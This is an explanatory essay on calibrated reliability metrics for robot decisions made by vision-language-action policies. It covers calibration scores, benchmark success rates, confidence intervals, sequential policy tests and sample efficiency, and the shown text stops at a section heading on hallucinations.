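# Calibrated reliability metrics for robot decisions

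## What would a probability that a robot's action is correct mean?

A calibrated reliability metric for a robot's decisions is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a decision will turn out right. Calibrated means that the estimates match the results, so about 80% of the decisions given a 0.8 turn out right. Such estimates matter most for robots that learn their behaviour from data, because they have no set of hand-written rules that would show when they will go wrong. Developers usually describe these robots with other figures, such as how often they complete a task, how well they predict the next camera image, how much practice they needed and how quickly they respond. Those figures describe a robot or a test, but none of them is the probability that the robot's next movement is right. Someone has to decide what "right" means before anyone can estimate that probability.

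### The robot and its task

A robot's policy is the learned program that maps what it observes to what it does next. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers typically build them on a language model that already handles images, so several VLA models produce movements much as a chatbot produces text, by generating a string of discrete symbols, or tokens. In OpenVLA, an openly available model, each token represents one dimension of the movement: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The model computes a probability for every possible token in each dimension, and the robot executes the most probable ones, as Zollo and Zemel explain in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

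Some policies instead produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one run. The model π0 generates continuous movements with a technique called flow matching, so it has no token probabilities.

The running example is the household task "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it." It comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulation benchmark of 130 tasks generated from descriptions of everyday human activity. Human experts steered the simulated arm through each task 50 times to provide demonstrations. People who test VLA models mostly use four suites of ten tasks. One suite varies where the objects stand, another varies which object to fetch, and a third varies the goal. The fourth consists of longer tasks, most of which combine two jobs. Each task has 50 starting positions, so a full pass through a suite yields 500 episodes. An episode,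 or rollout, is one attempt at a task from start to end.

### Four events that go by the name "correct"

Suppose the robot has opened the drawer and its gripper hovers over the bowl. The next action lowers the gripper onto the left rim. Is that action correct?

One answer is that an action is correct if it matches what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Behavioural cloning, the training method Liu and colleagues use, implies this standard because it adjusts the policy to shrink the difference between its output and the demonstrator's action. The standard is easy to apply wherever a demonstration exists, and it is the closest to what token probabilities measure. It is also rather odd, because if the demonstrators always took the bowl by the right rim, taking it by the left rim would count as an error even if the grip was secure.

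A weaker definition would count an action as correct if it leaves success possible. Lowering the gripper onto either rim would be correct, but sweeping the bowl off the table and out of reach would not, because no later action can recover it. However, almost every action in an ordinary episode meets this definition, including many clumsy ones. Whether an action meets it also depends on what the best conceivable controller could still achieve, and the robot's actual policy may be far worse.

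LIBERO instead scores whether the episode ends in success. The simulator checks a logical condition on the objects, such as whether the bowl is in the drawer, and stops as soon as the condition holds. If time runs out first, the episode counts as a failure. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) sets the limit at 4,000 simulator steps for the long tasks and 1,000 for the rest. Under the 1,000-step limit, a robot that would have put the bowl in the drawer at step 1,100 fails.

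The owner of the kitchen probably also cares that nothing comes to harm, which the benchmark's success condition doesn't check. The scene for the drawer task also contains a wine bottle, which is used in another task. If the robot knocks the bottle over but still gets the bowl into the drawer, it has succeeded by LIBERO's rule. To assign a probability to harmlessness, one has to specify which harms count and over what period, for example that nothing breaks and nobody gets hit within ten seconds. Without a fixed period the probability isn't useful, because some mishap may eventually follow any action. Zollo and Zemel make the related point that even a well-calibrated policy may produce actions that violate physical safety constraints.

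These events can have very different probabilities for the same movement. The left-rim grasp might have a 10% chance of matching the demonstrator, a 99% chance of leaving success possible, an 85% chance of ending in success and a 97% chance of harming nothing. An episode can succeed only if every action in it leaves success possible, so the probability of success can't exceed the probability that success remains possible. Logic doesn't fix the order of any other pair. "The probability that the action is correct" therefore has at least four possible meanings unless the event is named.

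### Success probability depends on what happens next

Episode success has a practical advantage over the alternatives, which is that a simulator can label it automatically, thousands of times. Write $Y=1$ if the episode succeeds and $Y=0$ if it fails. The success probability at time $t$ is then

$$P(Y=1 \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history (the images so far, the instruction and the earlier actions) and $a_t$ is the action the policy has chosen. Zollo and Zemel define a robot's confidence as an estimate of this quantity.

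The formula does not show that the outcome also depends on every action the policy takes afterwards, so the probability is not a property of the action alone. Suppose two policies lower the gripper with the same movement, which produces a firm hold 80% of the time and a slip 20%. The first policy succeeds in 95% of episodes after a firm hold and, because it tries again, in 70% after a slip. Its success probability at the moment of lowering the gripper is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The second policy is just as good after a firm hold but never retries after a slip, so its success probability is only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

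In reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, this quantity is the policy's action value function, usually written $Q^\pi$. It is the total future reward to expect after taking an action and then following policy $\pi$. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the expected reward is the success probability. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that the predictor of final reward with the smallest expected squared error is the reward so far plus $Q^\pi$. In a success-or-failure task, the reward so far is zero, so this predictor is just $Q^\pi$. Because $Q^\pi$ depends on the policy, if developers retrain the policy, the old probabilities no longer hold, even for actions that the old and new versions would both choose.

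A policy's own action probability can't be taken as the probability that the action is correct, as a small counterexample from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues shows. An episode has two steps, and at each step the policy chooses between two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Choosing $a'$ at the first step earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. The episode succeeds if the total reward reaches 1. An optimal policy must therefore choose $a'$ at the first step, but either action is optimal at the second, and the policy in the example picks each with probability 0.5. Every episode succeeds, yet someone who read the second action's probability as confidence would conclude that the robot had an even chance of failing.

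The 0.5 is exactly how often this policy, and the demonstrator it imitates, picks that action, but it is not the probability that the action is correct. A practical example is an empty gripper on an arm moving through free space. Whether the gripper is open or closed doesn't affect the task, and if the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy that imitates them well will spread its probability over both positions.

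An action probability can be low even when success is certain, and the opposite error also occurs. Zollo and Zemel point out that a policy may still give its next action a high probability after an irreversible failure, when the probability of success is close to zero. Experiments are needed to determine how well action probabilities predict success in ordinary episodes.

### How to score a stated probability

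A policy, or a separate program that watches it, can attach a confidence $C$ to each episode. The confidence is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

In words, episodes with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time.

In an invented example, a robot attempts the drawer task ten times. The program outputs a probability of 0.9 before five of the attempts, and four of those succeed. It outputs 0.3 before the other five, and two succeed. The overall success rate is 6 in 10.

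**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success. To compute it, one sorts the episodes into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar c_k - \bar y_k \rvert .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of episodes in bin $k$, $N$ is the total number of episodes, and $\bar c_k$ and $\bar y_k$ are the bin's mean confidence and success rate. The confident attempts have a gap of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the doubtful ones a gap of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

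The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If all ten attempts go into a single bin, the mean confidence and the success rate are both 0.6 and the ECE is zero, although the program is exactly as miscalibrated as before. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, discuss this defect and a deeper one. If a forecaster's stated values fill even a short interval, no method can reliably estimate the true ECE in all cases without further assumptions, and the worst-case error does not shrink with more data. Their alternative avoids bins by sorting the cases by stated probability and multiplying each case's error by its neighbour's. For a calibrated forecaster these products average out to zero, while a bias that neighbours share makes their average positive.

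Zollo and Zemel split 500 episodes into 12 bins of about 42 each. With so few episodes in a bin, chance can easily shift its success rate by six or seven percentage points, so a small difference in ECE between two robots is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

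In the example, each success at 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.01, and the one failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. Each success at 0.3 adds 0.49, and each failure adds 0.09. The penalties sum to 2.10, which gives a score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score is "proper", which means a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by stating anything other than their best estimate.

What makes the Brier score informative is that it splits into parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard split, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

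$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, here 0.1² = 0.01, so a smaller value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate. The groups succeed at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 away from the overall 0.6, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and depends only on the task and the policy, not on the forecaster. The total is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, as before.

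**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** charges each episode the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\,\big].$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is also proper, but it penalizes confident failures far more heavily than the Brier score does. A failed attempt with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. The Brier penalty for the same two cases rises only from 0.81 to just under 1. NLL is arguably the better metric when a confident failure would do damage, such as breaking glass.

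**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well the confidence ranks successes above failures. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. Ties count one half. The six successes and four failures in the example form 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

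### Perfect calibration without any skill

Now let other forecasters loose on the same ten attempts.

| What the forecaster states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.3, as above | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 or 0.4, for the same two groups | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 before each success, 0.49 before each failure | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A forecaster that always predicts the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. If six of ten attempts succeed, it gives each one 60%, whether the gripper is centred over the bowl or the arm has jammed against the cabinet. No threshold on its output is useful, because "stop below 70%" would halt every attempt and "stop below 50%" would halt none. Its calibration error and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

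Calibration is an old idea in weather forecasting. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes two forecasters who both pass the calibration test in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always announces a 50% chance of rain, and the other has a crystal ball and announces 0% or 100%, always correctly.

Though crude, a constant forecaster, which always states the average probability, can be hard to beat. Siegert describes a forecaster that faces six equally common kinds of case. It states the exact probability for five of them, but for the sixth, where the event happens 55% of the time, it states 100%. That overconfidence raises its Brier score to about 0.215, slightly worse than the constant forecaster's 0.21. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore use the constant forecaster as the baseline that any robot confidence measure should beat.

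The last row of the table shows the reverse case, which follows an example in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). This forecaster separates successes from failures perfectly, but it is very poorly calibrated because it gives every success a probability of 0.51 and every failure 0.49. Its Brier score is almost identical to the constant forecaster's (0.2401 against 0.2400), so Brier scores alone would not show how different the two are. Replacing 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0 would make this forecaster perfect, whereas no relabelling can improve the constant one.

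Going from the first row to the second repaired the calibration but left AUROC the same. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that AUROC stays the same whenever a correction preserves the order of the scores. Calibration can therefore be fixed later from a record of outcomes, but the signal must already distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This makes discrimination the harder property to obtain for a robot, and a report that gives a low ECE without AUROC leaves it out.

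### Two calibrated answers for one action

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. An episode happens once and either succeeds or fails, so nobody can observe that its probability of success was 0.7.

Suppose a robot attempts the drawer task 100 times. The bowl is in plain view in 75 attempts, and the robot succeeds in 60 of them. In the other 25, the bowl is half hidden behind the wine bottle, and the robot succeeds in 10. A program that receives only the instruction outputs 0.7 every time, which is calibrated because 70 of the 100 attempts succeed. A program that also receives the camera image outputs 0.8 when the bowl is in plain view and 0.4 when it is half hidden, matching the success rate in each case. When the robot next reaches for a half-hidden bowl, neither program is in error, even though the first gives the action a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4.

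Dawid concludes that a probability of this kind depends on the information behind it. He also shows that across the cases in which the less informed forecaster says 0.7, the better informed forecaster's values vary but average 0.7. He advises using the more detailed information when it is available, which here means trusting the 40%.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, a name Hans Reichenbach gave it in 1949. Any single case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency. This attempt, for example, is one of all attempts with this robot, one of the attempts with bowls, and one of the attempts with a half-hidden bowl in evening light. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) is about risk scores for people, but its argument also applies to robots. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group at once, because the cases any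 other predictor gets wrong form a group of their own. Passing many group tests doesn't settle individual cases either, because two models can agree equally well with the data on a large collection of groups and still disagree strongly about single cases (*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, 2022).

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a real problem, because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about. This seems right as engineering advice. A forecaster that always predicts the average success rate, for instance, fails when checked task by task, because few tasks will have exactly that rate. A household robot's confidence should be calibrated for fragile objects separately, and for the kitchen it works in.

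Limited data makes calibration hard to measure within each task. A LIBERO suite has 500 episodes, or 50 per task, so splitting each task's episodes into ten confidence bins leaves five per bin. One more failure in a bin would then lower an observed success rate of 80% to 60%.

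## What do a success rate and sample efficiency say about the next action?

A robot's success rate is the share of test episodes in which it completed the task. If the next episode is drawn at random from the same tests, and nothing else is known about it, the success rate is the best estimate of the probability of success before the robot moves. The constant forecaster uses this estimate. But the success rate doesn't account for anything that happens during the episode, such as the bowl rolling behind the cabinet ten seconds in.

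### Three success rates for π0.5

Physical Intelligence's model π0.5, the successor to π0, has a reported success rate of 96.9% on LIBERO, 28.0% on RoboLab and 16.9% on RoboCasa365. All three benchmarks simulate a robot arm doing household jobs, but the figures come from different training and different tests.

| Benchmark | Further training of π0.5 | Tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | LIBERO's own demonstrations | 40 tasks, in scenes nearly identical to the training scenes | 96.9% |
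| RoboLab | demonstrations on real robots | 120 simulated tasks, new to the policy | 28.0% |
| RoboCasa365 | 300 simulated kitchen tasks, 100 human demonstrations each | 50 tasks, 16 of them new to the policy | 16.9% |

The LIBERO figure comes from Physical Intelligence itself, which published success rates of 98.8%, 98.2% and 98.0% for the three suites of shorter tasks and 92.4% for the long tasks, an average of 96.85%. Hugging Face's software documentation page *π₀.₅ (Pi05) Policy* lists these rates beside the 97.5% that Hugging Face reached with 6,000 more training steps. At 500 episodes per suite, 96.85% means 63 failures in 2,000 episodes, 38 of them in the long suite.

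In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained the public version of π0.5 further on their kitchen tasks. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested a version fine-tuned only on DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, so that the policy could not benefit from practice in the simulator. The three figures come from different policies that share a name and a starting point, so even a perfect explanation of the gap between 96.9% and 16.9% would not give a single reliability for π0.5.

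Yang and colleagues criticize LIBERO because its training and test scenes are so alike. That similarity can't be the whole explanation, since the RoboCasa365 version also trained on that benchmark's own demonstrations. *FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) reports 86.0% for π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, after training on data from all 50. The difficulty and variety of the tasks evidently matter as well.

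Researchers also choose benchmarks for their success rates. In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the 16.9% and the 28.0% as reasons to avoid those two benchmarks. To study slow responses, they needed tasks that a policy almost always completes when nothing moves, so they picked four from LIBERO. The choice suited their purpose, but a reader who sees only the resulting near-perfect baseline will overestimate how well policies perform.

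The program around the policy also changes the result. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), π0.5 completed 17.6% of 250 episodes on the same 50 RoboCasa365 tasks, close to the original figure. With a supervising agent, the same policy completed 26.8%. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that AMP1, an agent that uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, reaches 82.8% on RoboLab. A different agent with the same language model reached 25.3% on a subset of 30 tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest score, 57.4%, of the four RoboCasa365 leaderboard entries in the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026).

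Some published figures that look like success rates measure partial progress. Physical Intelligence's original *π0.5* paper (2025) scores cleaning jobs in three real homes by roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%. A robot that always stopped halfway would score 50% on that scale but have a success rate of zero.

### What the average hides

The 16.9% on RoboCasa365 combines three very different groups of tasks. Eighteen are "atomic", meaning that they need a single skill such as opening a drawer, and π0.5 completed 39.6% of those episodes. The other 32 are composite tasks that chain several skills. The policy completed 7.1% of episodes on the 16 that were in its training data and 1.2% on the 16 that were not. The average is

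$$\frac{18 \times 39.6 + 16 \times 7.1 + 16 \times 1.2}{50} = 16.9 .$$

If the designers had picked 40 atomic tasks and five of each composite kind, the same policy would have scored 32.5% with the same success rate in each group.

Success rates can differ just as much between tasks within a group. *ZimaBlue* (2026) gives results for another policy on RoboCasa365, with 50 episodes per task. The policy averaged 78.1% on the atomic tasks, but it closed the fridge in 96% of episodes and the blender lid in only 42%. Among the composite tasks, it scrubbed the cutting board in 90% of episodes and packed identical lunches in 6%. Using 78% as the predicted chance of success for every atomic task would underestimate the rate for the fridge by about 18 percentage points and overestimate the rate for the blender lid by about 36.

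Success rates also vary with conditions within a single task. Yang and colleagues varied the scene in two simple tasks that involve putting a banana in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of episodes when they shifted the objects at random by up to 10 or 20 centimetres, but in only 62.5% when they shifted them by up to 30. It succeeded in 60% with the wrist camera out of its usual position and in 90% or more when the lighting changed. Across the whole benchmark, vaguer instructions cut its success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%.

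Before it acts, a robot often has the instruction and can see roughly where the objects are. The success rate for similar cases is then usually a better guide than the overall rate, but it is estimated from fewer episodes.

### How much can fifty trials show?

Suppose a robot completes the drawer task in 45 of 50 attempts. Its observed success rate is 90%, but a robot whose true rate is 85% could easily get the same result by luck. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, collects all the true rates that are compatible with the observation:

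$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 45 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If many testers each ran 50 attempts and computed the interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

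The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 82% to 98% here. It fails when all 50 attempts succeed, because it then gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

A robot that never fails during a test may still fail later. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Fifty attempts without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks a glass in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a breakage, or 50 hours of testing at one minute per attempt.

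Few robot tests come near that size. Yang and colleagues ran ten episodes per task, and they warn that the 95% interval for a single task is therefore about ±30 percentage points if the success rate is near 50%, and ±19 points if it is near 90%. To get much narrower intervals, they report results over many tasks together.

However, a narrow interval covers only chance variation between repeats of the same kind of test. With 2,000 episodes, the Wilson interval for π0.5's success rate on LIBERO runs from 96.0% to 97.5%, but the model's rate on RoboCasa365 is 80 points lower. No formula that uses only the number of successes and attempts can account for a move to a different kitchen.

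Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one, because both success rates are uncertain. If the first robot completes the drawer task in 45 of 50 attempts and a second completes it in 40 of 50, chance could easily produce the difference of ten percentage points. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that tests on physical robots often consist of only 10 to 60 trials.

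A tester might be tempted to keep going until one policy is clearly ahead. As *AnyRank* (2026) explains, choosing when to stop in this way produces too many false positives unless the analysis corrects for it. Snyder and colleagues build the correction into their method, N-SCORE. The tester runs the old and the new policy in pairs and keeps an evidence score $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair, the score changes to

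$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}} \times \big[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the progress of the new and the old policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, works like the stake in a bet, and the method sets it from the earlier pairs. The tester declares the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

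With a fixed stake of 0.5, for example, a pair multiplies $X$ by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds and leaves $X$ unchanged if both succeed. Eight wins without a loss would be enough to conclude that the new policy is better, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6.

Snyder and colleagues checked N-SCORE on more than 4,500 episodes with physical robots and 2,000 in simulation. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Part of the saving comes from partial credit, which distinguishes a policy that gets nine tenths of the way from one that never moves, although both have a success rate of zero. *AnyRank* extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies, where ten policies form 45 pairs.

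Such a test determines which policy is better on average over the chosen trials, but that policy may still be worse than the other at a specific action, such as reaching for a half-hidden bowl.

### Why the reliability of a step does not follow from the success rate

Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions per episode and succeeds in 90% of episodes. It is tempting to work backwards to a reliability for each decision. Let $q_t$ be the probability that decision $t$ does not ruin the episode, given that no earlier decision has. If an episode succeeds exactly when no decision ruins it, then

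$$P(Y=1) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_{100} = 0.9 .$$

This is one equation with 100 unknowns. If all the decisions are equally risky and independent, each has a reliability of $0.9^{1/100}$, or 99.9%. But the equation also holds if 99 decisions carry no risk and one, perhaps closing the gripper on the bowl, goes right 90% of the time. No $q_t$ can be below 0.9, because the other factors can't exceed 1.

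Even that limit no longer holds if "reliable" means free of mistakes and the robot can repair its mistakes. Suppose 5% of its decisions are wrong but only 2.1% of those errors are beyond repair. Each decision then has about a 0.001 probability of making the episode fail, so the success rate is again 90%, although step accuracy is 95% instead of 99.9%.

If all the risk is in the grasp, an operator who checks that one decision could prevent nearly every failure, but if the risk is spread evenly, no decision deserves more attention than the others. Lengthening the task from 100 to 200 decisions would lower the success rate from 90% to 81% if every decision is equally risky, but would leave it at 90% if the added decisions are harmless.

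Partial credit gives some information about where episodes fail. On RoboLab's complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of episodes but earned an average score of 0.44 out of 1 for intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that policies often fail in the final stages, but the averages don't quite establish this. Successful episodes score 1, so the failed ones must average about 0.35, which would also result if many of them failed near the middle or made no progress. Locating the risk requires a record of what happened at each stage.

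### What a Markov chain adds

Such records, with some extra assumptions, are enough to calculate the reliability of each stage. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for language-model agents, which are programs that plan, call software tools and try again. It sorts each step of a run into one of a few states and counts how often one state follows another. These counts are used to build an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and every run eventually ends in success or failure.

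The drawer task can serve as an invented example with two states, *reaching* for the bowl and *holding* it.

| From | Back to reaching | To holding | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Holding | 0.08 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Let $v_r$ and $v_h$ be the probabilities of eventual success from the two states. Each equals the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of moving to another state times the success probability there:

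$$v_r = 0.15\,v_r + 0.80\,v_h, \qquad v_h = 0.90 + 0.08\,v_r .$$

The solution is $v_r = 0.916$ and $v_h = 0.973$. For any number of states, $v = (I-Q)^{-1}R$, where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, $R$ holds the probabilities of going straight to success, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

This estimate improves on a success rate of 91.6% because it rises when the robot is holding the bowl. A variant of the formula allows for a time limit. In the example, the robot succeeds within two transitions 72% of the time and within four 89% of the time.

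This approach requires that someone can recognize the states from the record, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the run. Statements about repeated attempts also require the attempts to be independent.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests and accepts the chain only if it passes both. The first uses the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, to check whether a model that also uses the previous state does better. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the predicted distribution of times to success with the observed one.

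The combined test accepted the model on all 30 artificial data sets from a true chain. On 15 data sets from a process with a longer memory, the memory test rejected the model every time but the timing test never did, so using the timing test alone would have meant accepting a wrong model.

In a further experiment, the method fitted chains to 200 runs for each of seven simulated agent types. It then predicted the share of 200 new runs that would succeed by each step, with a largest error of 5.3 percentage points. These runs also came from Markov chains with added noise, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. It does not show whether real agents behave like one, and the study included no robots.

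Robots may well fail the memory test. A state called "reaching" would combine attempts where the bowl is in plain view with attempts where it is half hidden. If the robot has already missed twice, the bowl is probably half hidden, so the history contains information that the state omits. Splitting the state would help, but each new state would have fewer observations, making its estimates less certain. In one of the paper's own chains, the estimated chance of going directly from a "retry" state to success is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

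Repeated attempts offer another way to check whether an overall success rate mixes easy and hard cases. If a robot has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, independently, it succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time. If it always succeeds in nine kitchens and always fails in a tenth, two attempts in the same kitchen both succeed 90% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that hidden differences like these can only raise the rate of repeated success above the value for independent attempts, so a large excess is a sign of such a mix.

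### Successful episodes can be badly executed

An episode can count as a success even if the robot made mistakes along the way. Yang and colleagues show an episode in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but still completed the task. The simulator's success condition depended only on the final state of the scene.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how common poor execution is. They ran three VLA models on four simulated tasks with 500 scenes each and obtained 908 genuine successes. Two engineers watched the videos and rated each success as high, medium or low quality, and a third person settled disagreements. For picking up an object, high quality meant the robot went straight to it and lifted it without hesitating or dropping it, while low quality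 meant long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts.

The engineers rated 404 of the successes as high quality, 197 as medium and 307, about a third, as low. The ratings also showed a larger gap between models than the success counts did. When the task was to pick up an object, π0 succeeded in 161 of 500 scenes and SpatialVLA, another VLA model, in 191, but only 51 of π0's successes were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. The probability of a high-quality success was therefore 10% for π0 and 26% for SpatialVLA.

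The review found another 79 episodes that the simulator had wrongly counted as successes, for instance because the object was already in the right place at the start. When OpenVLA had to place one object on another, it had 13 such false successes and only 6 genuine ones. Successes can also be wrongly counted as failures. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* attributes most of AMP1's remaining failures on RoboLab to faults in the benchmark. A confidence estimate trained on such labels will also learn their errors.

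Valle and colleagues found that the most consistent automatic measure of quality was how abruptly the velocity of the robot's hand changes, averaged over the episode. Its rank correlation with the engineers' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order, was between 0.56 and 0.70 for the three models when the task was to pick up an object, but only 0.07 for OpenVLA when the task was to move one object next to another. Smooth motion can also end in a bad result. The engineers gave lower ratings to episodes in which the object ended up in the wrong orientation, since an open water bottle would spill, and the measures largely failed to reflect this.

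An owner who cares about clean execution needs the probability that the task succeeds and the execution is good. This can never exceed the probability of success alone, and in this study it was often less than half as large. The labels also take more work to collect. Rating the 908 videos took several sessions spread over 15 days, while a simulator checks its success condition automatically.

### Sample efficiency describes learning

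Sample efficiency is how much training data or practice a policy needs to reach a given performance. (In work on policy comparison, the term refers to the number of test trials.) For example, Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5, a VLA model from NVIDIA, on 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations per task, either directly or after pretraining on a broad set of other kitchen data. The table gives the model's average success rate on 50 tasks in ten kitchens that were not in the pretraining data.

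| Demonstrations per task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| 150 | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| 500 | 43.7% | 51.1% |

Training on 50 demonstrations after pretraining works about as well as training on 150 without it, and 150 works nearly as well as 500. Nasiriany and colleagues describe this as a roughly threefold gain in data efficiency. That matters a great deal to anyone who has to pay people to steer a robot through hundreds of demonstrations.

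Sample efficiency has little bearing on whether the robot should lower its gripper now. One policy reached a 42.2% success rate with 150 demonstrations, and another reached 43.7% with 500. The first learned more efficiently, but both now succeed about equally often, and the difference in efficiency doesn't help predict which will miss the bowl. A less efficient policy can even be more reliable than a more efficient one if it was trained on much more data.

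Training data affects a robot's reliability through coverage, which is how well the data represents the robot's current situation. In RoboCasa365, for example, π0.5 had a success rate of 7.1% on composite tasks from its training data and 1.2% on new ones that the designers considered similarly difficult. A sample-efficient robot may need fewer examples to handle a situation, but it still needs relevant ones.

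The number of demonstrations is a poor measure of coverage. After pretraining alone, GR00T N1.5 completed no episodes in the ten new kitchens on composite tasks it had already been trained on elsewhere. Later training can also undo what a policy has learned. In another experiment, Nasiriany and colleagues trained the model on 65 atomic tasks, where it reached a 41.5% success rate, and then on longer tasks in three further phases. Its success rate on the atomic tasks fell to 10.6%, even though it had by then been trained on more data in total.

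To judge the next action, we need to know whether the current camera image and instruction resemble cases the policy has learned to handle. If they don't, the policy has high epistemic uncertainty, which more relevant data would reduce. Estimating this uncertainty requires a separate method that examines that input.

More data might also make a robot's stated confidence more accurate, but success rates at several training-set sizes can't show whether it does. Suppose a program assigns 90% confidence to success before every episode of GR00T N1.5. It is overconfident by 69 percentage points with 50 demonstrations and no pretraining, but by only 39 with 500 demonstrations and pretraining, although the program has not changed. Nasiriany and colleagues measured success at each size, but not calibration. A proper test would record a confidence for every episode at each training-set size and report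 both AUROC and calibration error, so that a higher success rate isn't mistaken for better confidence estimates.

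## Do accurate predictions and few hallucinations make an action right?

Low hallucination rates and accurate predictions don't guarantee that an action is right. A robot can plan with only real objects and still do the wrong thing, and it can predict almost every pixel of the next few seconds but miss the slip that ruins the task. Hallucination rates and prediction scores measure whether a model has the right objects in its plan or the right events in its forecast, and mistakes in either certainly cause failures. These metrics seem more relevant to the next action than success rates and sample efficiency, which describe past tests and training.

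### What counts as a hallucination

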